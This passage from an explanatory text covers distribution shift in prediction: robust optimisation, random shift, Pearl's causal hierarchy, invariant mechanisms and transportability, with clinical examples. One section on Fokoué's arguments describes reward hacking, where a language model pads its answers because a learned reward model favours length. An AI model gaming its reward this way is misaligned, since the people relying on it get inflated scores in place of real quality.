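min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 analysis of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In many modern versions, U contains every distribution within some radius of the training data. A radius of zero gives ordinary ERM. To guard against an unrepresentative sample, statisticians often use a radius that shrinks as data accumulate. Guarding against distribution shift requires a radius that does not shrink, because collecting more training data does not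 make the target environment any more similar to the training environment.

The size of the set U determines which predictor is the robust choice. Suppose a second diagnostic model errs on 12% of patients in both groups, and U contains every mix in which group B makes up at most a share b of patients. The first model's worst risk is 5% + 15% × b, and the second's is always 12%, so the robust choice is the first model if b is below 47% and the second if it is above. A developer who allows for 60% will pick the second model, whose error rate is two percentage points lower than the first's if the mix becomes 40/60 but 5.5 points higher if it stays at 90/10.

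Very large sets of allowed distributions make robust predictions too conservative. Suppose a forecaster states the probability of an event and is scored by squared error, and the event happened 90% of the time in training. If the true rate could be anything from 80% to 100%, the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected loss is 80%, because the best robust forecast is always the allowed rate nearest to 50%. Once the range extends down to 50%, the robust forecast is 50%, regardless of the 90% rate seen in training. In the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, robust training of this kind could narrow the accuracy gap between environments but lowered accuracy in the training environment.

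*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that a radius can also protect prediction sets. If the target scores could arise from moving each calibration score by at most η, then adding η to the conformal threshold preserves the guarantee. Adding η also works when the threshold is estimated by robust optimisation. A small η suits an instrument that reads slightly high better than it suits the change from 90/10 to 40/60, because a change of mix can shift part of the score distribution far.

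### Shift as many small random changes

Worst-case methods prepare for the most damaging shift within the radius, but real shifts may be more haphazard. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in all. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics from the other to build a 95% interval for the second site's result.

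Intervals that assumed no shift contained the result too rarely. Adjusting for covariate shift did not fix this and sometimes lowered coverage further, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Worst-case intervals did reach 95% coverage, but they were much wider than necessary. This was true even though Jin and colleagues had used data to set the radius, which a developer could rarely do.

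The alternative they favour treats the shift as random. In the version that Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, set out, one divides all possible cases into many small cells of equal probability, multiplies each cell's probability by an independent random factor, and rescales the total to 1. Each cell combines inputs with outcomes, so P(Y | X) changes slightly as well. For any quantity f that one can calculate for each case, the difference between its averages in two samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ is then approximately normal, with variance

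(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + v) × Var(f).

The first two terms are ordinary sampling error. The third, v, measures the strength of the shift, and collecting more cases from the same two environments does not reduce it. If v is 0.001, an estimate of an average in the target environment based on a million training cases is no more accurate than one based on 1,000 cases from the target environment.

Because v is the same for every f, a developer can estimate it from the inputs and apply it to the unseen outcomes. Jin and colleagues used a simple version of this. They adjusted for differences in participants' characteristics, then let the unexplained part of the result shift by as many standard deviations as those characteristics had typically shifted between the two sites. The resulting intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much shorter than the worst-case ones. However, the laboratories were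 trying to copy one another, so their differences were more likely to be small and accidental than large and systematic. Jin and colleagues warn that the model may not fit if one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people.

Under random shift, weighting individual cases is a mistake because the weights fit accidental fluctuations. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead give one weight to each whole data set, according to how well its average inputs match those of the target environment. They predicted incomes in other US states from Californian census records, then added growing amounts of data from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. For Texas, a little Puerto Rican data helped every method, but larger amounts raised the error under equal weighting and under importance weighting. With one weight per data set, the error stayed low. For Washington state, the Puerto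 Rican data only made predictions worse, and the method gave them a weight close to zero.

The change from 90/10 to 40/60 is too large to be the sum of many small random changes. Most real shifts probably have both a systematic and a random part, and Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, account for both. They look for inputs whose averages have moved further than random shift would explain, and apply importance weights only for those inputs. In the example, that would mean weighting by group but not for minor differences in, say, blood pressure. They treat the rest of the shift as extra variance, which widens the intervals. They also average the model's predictions over a blend of training and target inputs, which reduces sampling error. If the shift is purely random, with 1,000 cases from each environment and v at 0.001, the best blend gives the training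 inputs a third of the weight.

They tried this on one of the replication projects, on a study whose organisers had deliberately chosen dissimilar groups of participants, and on incomes in US states. In all three, typical errors were lower than with standard covariate-shift methods, by up to 40% on one hypothesis in the replication data. Coverage was good in the first two. It improved for the states, but the intervals still missed too often for several targets, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes there may have shifted more than inputs, contrary to the assumption of a single v.

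### What has to stay fixed

Two new hospitals could have the same 40/60 mix and the same distribution of every recorded input. The model might err on 20% of group B at one and 50% at the other, because doctors at the second diagnose the disease by a different standard. The true risks would then be 14% and 32%, but any method that uses only the training data and the hospitals' unlabelled records must give the same answer for both, because those records are statistically identical.

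Importance weighting gives 14%, because it holds P(Y | X) fixed. A random-shift model assumes that outcomes moved about as much as the inputs did, so it gives 14% with a margin that depends on how far the inputs moved. Robust optimisation allows for 32% only if the developer made the set large enough. Label-shift correction applies only if P(X | Y) has stayed the same. A hundred confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital would usually be enough to tell 14% from 32%. Without them, the developer needs a reason from outside the data to believe that a particular relation has stayed the same, or has changed by no more than a known amount.

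## Why can data from one environment not settle what happens in another?

Suppose a clinic records whether each patient sleeps badly (X = 1) and whether each is depressed (Y = 1). It finds that 40% of patients have both problems, 40% have neither, 10% only sleep badly, and 10% are only depressed. A predictor trained on these records gives a bad sleeper an 80% chance of depression. The clinic then opens a branch in another town, where 74% of patients sleep badly, compared with 50% at the original clinic. Nobody has assessed the new patients for depression yet, so the clinic has only its old records and the new sleep data to estimate how likely a bad sleeper there is to be depressed.

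### Two directions, identical data

Bad sleep may cause depression. If the new branch stands beside a noisy road, more people there sleep badly, but sleep affects mood as it did before. In this case, called covariate shift, the chance that a bad sleeper is depressed is still 0.80.

Depression may instead cause bad sleep. Suppose a factory closure has raised the rate of depression to 90%, while 80% of depressed patients and 20% of the others sleep badly, as before. The share of bad sleepers is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, the same as beside the noisy road, and

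P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (0.9 × 0.8)/0.74 ≈ 0.97.

This is label shift. The gap between the towns is wider for good sleepers, of whom 20% are depressed in the noisy town and 69% in the town that lost its factory. In the noisy town, the best rule classifies bad sleepers as depressed and good sleepers as not depressed, and it misclassifies 20% of patients. In the town that lost its factory, classifying everyone as depressed works better and misclassifies 10%. Classifying everyone as depressed in the noisy town would misclassify 36%.

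As with the two new hospitals in the previous section, the available records are identical in both cases. Importance weighting would give 0.80 and label-shift correction 0.97, and neither calculation would reveal a problem. More records of the same kind would not help, because both accounts imply the same distribution for those records.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) includes a theorem about agents that adapt to many shifts. It also makes the same point about prediction in general, that the joint distribution of two variables is not usually enough to determine which causes the other. An experiment could determine this. If the original clinic gave randomly chosen patients a treatment that restored good sleep, 20% of them would be depressed if sleep is the cause, and 50% if it is the effect. A few dozen patients would usually be enough to tell.

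Even if the clinic knows the causal direction, it also needs to know which part of the process changed. Suppose depression causes bad sleep, and the new branch differs only in using a more sensitive sleep questionnaire, which flags 98% of depressed patients and 50% of the others. If half the patients are depressed, the questionnaire again flags 74%, and a flagged patient has a 66% chance of depression.

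### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an invented drug to show how much answers can differ between levels.

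| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would have survived with it? | 2% |

A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug raises their chance of survival from 70% to 100%, but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Nearly all resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, so most of the patients who take it are those it helps. The drug looks beneficial in the records because treated patients survive more often than untreated patients, of whom only 32% survive. Yet 40% of all patients would survive if nobody took it.

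If a hospital switched to treating everyone, the switch itself would cause a distribution shift. A predictor trained on the old records would predict that 74% of treated patients survive, but only 25% would.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, since nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, point out that experiments can answer some of them. Staff could record whether each patient's doctor would have prescribed the drug, and then assign it at random. They would find that the patients whom doctors would have left untreated survive 5% of the time with the drug and 32% without it. The experiment still could not determine the 2% figure, because that depends on how the same patient would fare both with and without the drug.

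### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the answers at a lower level generally do not determine those at a higher one. They fix a list of variables, each with finitely many possible values, and consider every structural causal model over those variables that has no causal loops. Two models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. For a given true model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher. In that case, anyone who knew all the lower-level answers could build any model that fits them and use it to find the higher-level answers.

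The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero, which is why the levels are usually said to remain distinct "almost always". In the exceptions, the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional one. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X, a complete set of experiments determines every counterfactual. Intervention never collapses to association, whatever the true model.

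The proof constructs alternatives to the true model. To show that observations do not determine the effects of interventions, it needs an alternative that produces the same observations but gives a different result under some intervention. If the variables influence one another, a model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them at once meets this requirement. At the clinic, the hidden variable would be a lottery that assigns each patient one of the four combinations of sleep and mood, with probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The records would look the same, but improving a patient's sleep would not change their mood.

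If the variables do not influence one another, the rival model needs an influence that never appears in the records. For example, suppose two fair coins are flipped for each patient. In the true model, the first coin determines treatment and the second determines recovery, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival, doctors treat patients whose coins match, and patients recover if their first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but doctors never treat them because their coins don't match. Treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records of both models. But if doctors treated everyone, 50% would recover in the true model and 75% in the rival.

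A randomised trial can fail to distinguish a treatment that does nothing from one that reverses each patient's outcome, so that those who would recover without it do not recover with it, and vice versa. If half the patients belong to each type, 50% recover in both the treated and untreated groups, as could also happen if the treatment did nothing. But if the treatment reverses outcomes, every treated patient who failed to recover would have recovered without it. To prove the general result, Bareinboim and colleagues swap the responses of two types of patient with a small probability, which changes some counterfactual answers but no interventional ones. This works whenever the variables have some non-trivial probabilistic relation, as they do in almost every model.

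The theorem guarantees that lower-level data cannot answer some higher-level questions, but the data can still narrow the possible answers. In the drug example, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 7.5% took it and died. Treating everyone would not change what happened to them. The records don't show how the other 71% would fare if treated, so survival under universal treatment could be anywhere from 21.5%, if they all died, to 92.5%, if they all lived. Survival with no one treated lies between 22.7% and 51.7% by similar reasoning. Because these ranges overlap, the records cannot show whether the drug saves lives overall.

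Assumptions could fill such gaps, but *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that statistical data cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let experiments settle counterfactuals in general, even when the time order of the variables is known. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the distance between levels by the extra information needed to answer the higher-level questions. It concludes that, in worst-case families of models, training on observations need not produce competence with interventions. This result leaves open how typical such families are.

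### Pearl's case against curve fitting

Well before this proof, Pearl used the hierarchy to argue that machine learning systems trained on records such as a shop's sales data are fitting curves, however elaborate the curves. Sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. The shop had particular reasons for its earlier price rises, and customers may react differently this time.

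Some researchers objected that deep learning tries to avoid overfitting, whereas curve fitting tries to maximise fit. Pearl replied that the objective makes no difference if the system optimises some property of the data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". In the clinic example, cross-validation, a penalty on complexity and a larger network all use only the same records, which are identical whether sleep affects mood or mood affects sleep.

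*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) lists lack of robustness among the obstacles that causal models can overcome. The earlier paper made the stronger claim that robustness *requires* a causal model of the environment, because associations alone do not reveal which mechanisms have changed. That claim is too strong, because the clinic could predict correctly in the noisy town if it knew only that P(Y | X) had stayed the same, which it could have learned from experience with similar branches. Causal knowledge is another good reason to believe in such stability.

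### Are three failures of AI all causal blindness?

Fokoué extends Pearl's argument to three well-known failures of AI systems, and argues that reward hacking, hallucination and poor performance under distribution shift are all forms of causal blindness. The hierarchy theorem supports this diagnosis much better for some of these failures than for others.

One of Fokoué's simulations shows how a classifier can fail when its environment changes. The classifier sees a shape and a colour. Shape predicts the label about 85% of the time in both training and use. Colour agrees with the label in up to 98% of training cases, but the relation reverses in use. When the training agreement is 98%, ERM is right only 14% of the time in use, while a predictor restricted to shape stays near 85%. The training data would have been identical if shape had been the feature due to reverse, so no method could have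 determined from those data alone that shape was the feature to rely on.

In another simulation, a misleading feature changes sign. ERM's squared error rises to about 18 times its training level, regardless of sample size, while the causal predictor's error rises by only 6%. This gap is weaker evidence for the causal approach than it seems, because only the causal predictor is given the common cause that made the feature misleading. Ordinary regression would also learn to ignore the feature if it were given that variable.

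A model can also fail under shift without relying on a misleading feature. The diagnostic model in the previous section did worse only because more patients came from a group it already handled badly. More training data from that group might have helped, and no mistake about the causes of the disease needed correcting.

Reward hacking arises when developers train a language model on human ratings. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If good answers in the rated sample tended to be long, the reward model may assign higher scores for length itself, and the language model can raise its score by padding. The theorem does apply here, because padding is an intervention on length, while the reward model learned from answers in which nobody had set length independently of quality. In Fokoué's simulation,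 raters care only about quality, but the fitted reward gives length a weight of about 0.53.

Fokoué proposes measuring the effect of quality on ratings by randomly assigning answer templates that alter format independently of content. This would measure the effect of format instead, which is useful to know, but the experiment would need changing to measure the effect of quality. If raters turned out to prefer padded answers, the reward model would be correct that padding causes higher ratings, and the language model would still pad. The problem would then be using ratings to measure quality, not mistaking correlation for causation.

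The claim applies to hallucination mostly by analogy. Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, such as by giving a person an attribute that often accompanies their family name in the training text. Fokoué attributes this to training that fits P(Y | X) rather than P(Y | do(X)). But where a particular person was born is a question about association, and a model that had learned P(Y | X) well for that person's full name would answer it correctly. The theorem concerns questions that remain open even with unlimited observations, whereas more text about the person could correct this mistake. If no such text exists, the model should express uncertainty, which is a matter of calibration.

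Causal blindness is a better description when the question concerns the effect of an action. For example, a text may report only that healthy people take a supplement, when the question is whether taking it would improve someone's health. The proposed remedy for hallucination is to average an answer's reward over irrelevant features of the context. This requires identifying those features first, and none of Fokoué's four simulations tests the remedy.

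### What the theorem does not rule out

The proof does not support Fokoué's further conclusion that systems trained only on observational data, including virtually all current language models, are provably confined to association. It covers only passive records of the variables in question, with no assumptions added, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that it is not a general impossibility result for causal inference.

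Assumptions can make up the difference. Suppose the hospital in the drug example assumes that blood pressure is the only thing linking doctors' prescriptions to patients' resistance. It can then calculate survival within each blood-pressure group and average over the groups:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) P(z).

All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, as do 1.6% of the other treated patients. Since 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure, the weighted average survival rate is 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% ≈ 25%. This is the correct answer, and calculating it requires only the records and the formula. However, the formula came from the assumption, and Pearl notes for a similar three-variable case that the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. Pearl (2022) describes machine learning as excellent at estimating such a formula but "almost helpless"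 at finding it.

Under other assumptions, passive data can reveal the direction of causation. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that such data determine the whole causal model when the variables are continuous, their relations are linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise is not normally distributed. The clinic's records do not meet these conditions because their variables are yes-or-no rather than continuous.

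Training data can also contain interventions. The results of a randomised trial are level-two information, and a system can gather more by acting and observing the consequences. Asked about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, Pearl placed it at "level one and three-fourths" (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*), because a program can learn which of the moves it has tried works better but needs a causal model to judge an untried move or a new combination. A chess program that knows the rules already has such a model of the board.

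Language models can experiment too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Precup (2026) reports a task in which people and models chose their own tests to find out which objects caused an effect. Some models came close to human accuracy, though they often explored less efficiently. Both people and models were worse at identifying a rule when the effect needed several objects together.

Text about causes complicates the argument most. After trying ChatGPT, Pearl told Mackenzie that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information from levels two and three. For example, a sentence reporting that sleep treatment reduced depression in a trial describes the result of an intervention, so passively reading it is quite different from passively observing patients. How a language model uses such sentences is a separate question, and the model can inherit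 their errors.

A model trained on every trial on sleep and depression might accurately estimate how strongly each affects the other. To advise the clinic's new branch, it would still need information about the noisy road, the factory closure or the new questionnaire.

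## Why should a predictor built on causes survive a change of environment?

The noisy road, the factory closure and the new questionnaire each changed only one step in the process that produced the clinic's records. Causal theorists expect many changes of environment to work this way. If they are right, a developer can look for the steps that stay the same and build the predictor on them.

### Independent mechanisms

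Take the factory closure, in the version of the story where depression causes bad sleep. Probability theory allows two descriptions of the clinic's records:

P(mood, sleep) = P(mood) P(sleep | mood) = P(sleep) P(mood | sleep).

In the first description, the closure changes only P(mood), because it does not alter how depression affects sleep. In the second, it changes both factors, because bad sleep becomes more common and a bad sleeper becomes more likely to be depressed. The developer can therefore reuse part of the first description, which follows the causal arrow, but no part of the second.

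With more variables, the causal description has one factor for each variable given its causal parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Each factor describes one *mechanism*. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) states the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a change in one mechanism neither influences the others nor gives information about them. The paper points out that a developer who knows the causal graph can then estimate each mechanism from a different data set. In the toy lung cancer example, one hospital could supply records of smoking and cancer, and another records of cancer, allergy and cough. Multiplying the factors gives the joint distribution of all four variables, even though neither hospital recorded them all.

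*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) explains the intuition behind the principle, which is that a mechanism belongs to the physical world and does not depend on what goes into it. Smoke damages a lung in the same way whether few people smoke or many. The principle is less secure where people are part of the mechanism. Doctors may get better at recognising a disease they see more often, so a change in how common it is can alter how they diagnose it.

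Prediction in a new environment also requires some mechanisms to stay the same. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) assume that a change of environment alters only some of the mechanisms, which they call the "sparse mechanism shift hypothesis". A pandemic might change who falls ill, who goes to hospital and how staff record symptoms, leaving a developer little to reuse.

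### Predicting from direct causes

Suppose the equation for the outcome is Y := f(parents, U), where the noise U is independent of the parents. Among cases whose parents have the values x, the outcome is f(x, U), so

P(Y ≤ y | parents = x) = P(f(x, U) ≤ y).

The right-hand side depends only on f and the distribution of U. An intervention on any variable other than Y, including its parents and effects, changes neither, so the distribution of Y given its parents stays the same. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

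Effects of Y have no such protection, which is why the factory closure changed the chance of depression given bad sleep.

### A linear example

A small model shows what a developer gains and loses by ignoring effects:

- X₁ := U₁
- Y := X₁ + U_Y
- X₂ := cY + U₂

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Only c, the strength of Y's effect on X₂, differs between environments, and it is 1 in training. The three noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is squared error.

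Given X₁, the outcome Y has mean X₁ and variance 1. In training, X₂ is a second measurement of Y, also with variance 1. The two are equally precise, so the best prediction is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2, with an expected error of 0.5. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁, with an expected error of 1.

In an environment with a different c, substituting the equations gives

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ½(1 − c)X₁ + ½(2 − c)U_Y − ½U₂.

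The three terms on the right are independent, so the expected squared error is

¼[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1] = ½(c² − 3c + 3).

A predictor that uses only X₁ has an error of 1 for every c, because only U_Y is left unexplained. The last column of the table gives the error of the best predictor when c is known, which is 1/(1 + c²).

| c | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | X₁ alone | Best predictor for that c |
|---|---|---|---|
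| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two predictors perform equally well when c² − 3c + 1 = 0, which gives c = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62. Between those values, the predictor that uses both inputs is better. So the effect can lose more than half its strength, or more than double it, before ignoring it becomes the better choice. If the effect reverses, ignoring it is much safer.

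Which predictor does better on average depends on how much the environments vary. If c has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s across target environments, the average error of the two-input predictor is ½(1 + s²), so X₁ alone does better only if s is above 1. More generally, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, for models of this form, a predictor trained on pooled data from several environments never has a lower average error than the causal one if the strength of the effect averages zero. They also show that if it averages some other value, the causal predictor has the lower average error once the environments vary enough.

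### The best worst case

When c is 0, X₂ is pure noise and no predictor can have an error below 1. Predicting from X₁ alone gives an error of 1 in every environment, so if c might be 0, no predictor has a lower worst-case error. If c can take any value, every linear predictor that gives X₂ nonzero weight has an unbounded worst-case error.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this in general. Consider every target distribution Q in which Y has the same distribution given its parents as in training, while everything else may differ in any way. Then the predictor E[Y | parents] solves

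min over f of max over Q of E_Q[(Y − f(X))²].

No rival predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than the causal predictor. For any target environment, there is a second one with the same joint distribution of Y and its parents, but where the other inputs are noise unrelated to either. The causal predictor has the same risk in both environments. In the second, the rival cannot do better than the causal predictor, because its extra inputs contain no information about Y. So for every environment, there is another in which the rival's risk is at least as high as the causal predictor's risk in the first.

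*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites a stronger result by Nicolai Meinshausen for linear models. If interventions can affect every variable except Y and can be arbitrarily strong, only the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk.

A predictor that is best in the worst case can be a poor choice for the shift that actually happens. If the developer knows that c will stay between 0.5 and 2, the two-input predictor has a worst-case error of 0.875, lower than the causal predictor's 1. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that shifts had to be strong before causal inputs gave the best accuracy, and their tests on real data also give reason to doubt that causal inputs are the best choice for the shifts that actually happen.

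*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) compares the causal function with a predictor that has the lowest worst-case risk over a chosen set of interventions. That predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's if the real interventions all belong to the set, but it can be higher if some fall outside it. The choice between them therefore depends on how confident the developer is about the size of the shift and how much harm a large error would do.

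### What the guarantee requires

A predictor built on the causes of Y will keep working in a new environment only if the mechanism that produces Y from those causes stays the same. If the clinic's new branch diagnoses depression by a stricter standard, even a predictor based on the true causes of depression will be wrong there.

The developer must also have recorded all the parents. A missing parent does no harm if it is unrelated to the inputs and has the same distribution everywhere, because it then acts as part of the noise. A hidden confounder is more serious. Suppose general health H affects both exercise X and fitness Y:

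X := H + U_X and Y := X + H + U_Y,

where H and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. ERM on exercise alone learns to predict 1.5X, because people who exercise more also tend to be healthier. Its error is 1.5, while the causal function, which predicts X, has an error of 2. Now suppose a programme assigns exercise at random, with the same variance as before. The error of 1.5X rises to 2.5 and the error of the causal function stays at 2.

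When there is hidden confounding, ordinary training finds the wrong function even with the right inputs. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if at least one possible intervention breaks the link between the inputs and the hidden causes. But in a model like this one, with a single input and normal noise, observations alone do not identify the causal function. The developer would need an experiment or another source of variation in exercise that is unrelated to health.

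Another problem is that an invariant relation may still be unknown for values that never occurred in training, such as a dose twice as large as any in the records. Christiansen and colleagues show that predicting beyond the training range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. The linear example made such an assumption when it used a straight line.

Selection into the records can also create unstable relations. Butler and colleagues describe a predictor of readmission for heart failure, developed at a specialised hospital with strict admission criteria. In their example, heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can lead to admission. Patients without asthma therefore need worse heart failure to be admitted, which makes asthma look protective. The strength of this false relation changes at a community hospital that admits patients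 more freely.

### Carrying a prediction to a new hospital

In the toy lung cancer example, a marker for the hospital had an arrow to allergy because the second hospital's region had more allergies:

hospital → allergy → cough ← lung cancer ← smoking

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of such graphs, known as *selection diagrams*. A missing arrow from the marker is a strong assumption, because it means the mechanism is the same in the source and target environments. A quantity is *transportable* if the diagram and the available data uniquely determine its value in the target environment.

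The chance that a coughing non-smoker has lung cancer is transportable here, provided the second hospital can say how common the allergy is. Write P for the first hospital and P* for the second. Allergy and lung cancer are unrelated, so

P*(cough | cancer) = Σₐ P(cough | cancer, a) P*(a),

where a is the presence or absence of the allergy. The first factor comes from the first hospital's records, because the marker has no arrow to cough. The second factor needs only a survey of allergies.

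In the toy data, 77% of people with cancer but no allergy have a cough, as do nearly all people with both. Among people without cancer, the figures are 13% without the allergy and 65% with it. At the second hospital, where 90% have the allergy, the formula predicts a cough in about 98% of people with cancer and 60% of people without. At both hospitals, a third of non-smokers have cancer, so we can use Bayes' rule to calculate, without any diagnoses from the second hospital, that a coughing non-smoker there has a 45% chance of cancer, compared with 58% at the first.

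The same kind of calculation can apply a trial's result to a population with a different age mix, by averaging the effects in each age group, weighted by the group's share of the new population. But if staff at the second hospital also recorded coughs differently, the marker would need an arrow to cough. The first hospital's records could not then be used to estimate how often cancer leads to a recorded cough at the second, and the formula would fail.

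### Finding the safe inputs

Often a developer has no data from the target environment and wants to know which inputs are safe to use without any correction. The diagram can answer this through its paths, where a path may follow arrows in either direction. A set of inputs is safe if it blocks every path between the marker and Y. Two rules determine what blocks a path:

- Using a variable as an input blocks any path through it, unless two arrowheads on the path meet at that variable. Such a variable is a *collider*, as cough is in "allergy → cough ← lung cancer".
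- A collider blocks the path when the predictor leaves it out. Using the collider, or any of its effects, opens the path.

In the example, a predictor that uses only smoking is safe because cough blocks the path from the hospital to lung cancer when it is not an input. Adding cough as an input opens the path, and also adding a record of allergies blocks it again.

When there are no hidden common causes, there is a single largest safe set. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the rule for finding it, which is to take all the inputs and remove each direct effect of Y whose mechanism shifts, along with everything downstream of those effects. The remaining set includes all the recorded parents of Y and every effect whose mechanism is stable, unless that effect is downstream of a removed one.

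In one example, skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms in a linear model where each noise term has variance 1. Both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t between the source and target environments, while the mechanism of the other symptom stays the same.

| Inputs | Error in the target environment |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom (largest safe set) | 1/2 |
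| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Keeping the stable symptom halves the error without making it depend on the shift, so a developer who kept only the causes would lose accuracy without making the error any more stable. Using all four inputs is best if t is below about 1.22, and it beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.45. With hidden common causes, there may be many safe sets that the developer cannot enlarge without making them unsafe, instead of one largest set. Kostin and colleagues note that the number of such sets can reach 2 to the power d/4 for d inputs, or 1,024 for 40 inputs.

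The rule also throws away some stable information. Suppose doctors choose between two tests, partly on their impression of whether the patient is ill, and their habits differ between hospitals. The choice of test is an effect of illness with a shifting mechanism, so the rule removes both the choice and the test result. But each test works in the same way everywhere. The method that Liu and colleagues study keeps the result by treating the choice as if someone had imposed it:

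P(ill | result, do(test)) ∝ P(ill) P(result | test, ill).

This formula leaves out P(test | ill), the factor that changes between hospitals.

Liu and colleagues prove that using all the stable information in this way does not always give the lowest worst-case risk. For example, suppose 20% of patients are ill and doctors give each patient one of two tests. One test is useless, and the other is right 80% of the time for both ill and healthy patients. Always predicting a 20% chance of illness has a squared error of 0.16. The formula has an error of 0.118 if everyone gets the good test, but 0.170 if doctors give the useless test to every ill patient and the good one to every healthy patient. The worst case includes this way of assigning tests, although no real hospital is likely to use it.

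### Predicting severe dementia

Butler and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. It has two possible inputs: whether the patient has a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and the level of p-tau217, a biomarker of the disease. Their diagram has these arrows:

- clinic → donepezil
- neurodegeneration → donepezil
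- neurodegeneration → p-tau217
- neurodegeneration → severe dementia

Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there suggests that severe dementia is close. Others prescribe it at the first symptoms. A model trained at the first kind of clinic would rate too many patients at the second kind as high-risk. In the diagram, donepezil is a collider between the clinic and neurodegeneration, so using it as a predictor opens a path between the clinic and the outcome, which using the biomarker alone avoids.

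Neither input is a cause of severe dementia in this diagram, and nobody can record neurodegeneration directly. A developer who used only causal parents would therefore have no inputs, but the biomarker is still usable under the path rules. Butler and colleagues recommend dropping the prescription unless stress tests suggest that the shift does little harm to performance or data from the new clinic allow a correction. Their case study uses no patient data, so it gives no estimate of how much accuracy would be lost or saved by using the biomarker alone.

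The recommendation also assumes that the diagram is right to leave out certain arrows. Developers often train such models on volunteers in research studies, whose disease may be less advanced than that of patients at an ordinary clinic. If so, the marker would need an arrow to neurodegeneration, and the biomarker would no longer be safe. The marker would also need an arrow to p-tau217 if the clinics' laboratories used different assays. Records from several clinics could reveal such differences only if those clinics already differ from one another in the way that the new one will.

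## Can invariant relations be learned without knowing the causal graph?

The dementia diagram in the previous section came from people who understood the disease and the clinics. For many data sets nobody can draw such a diagram, but the developer has records from several hospitals, states or years. If the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in all of them, the developer might find it by searching for relations that do not change from one environment to the next.

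### Testing every subset of the inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into an algorithm called *invariant causal prediction*. The developer marks each case with its environment, chooses an error rate α such as 5%, and takes two steps:

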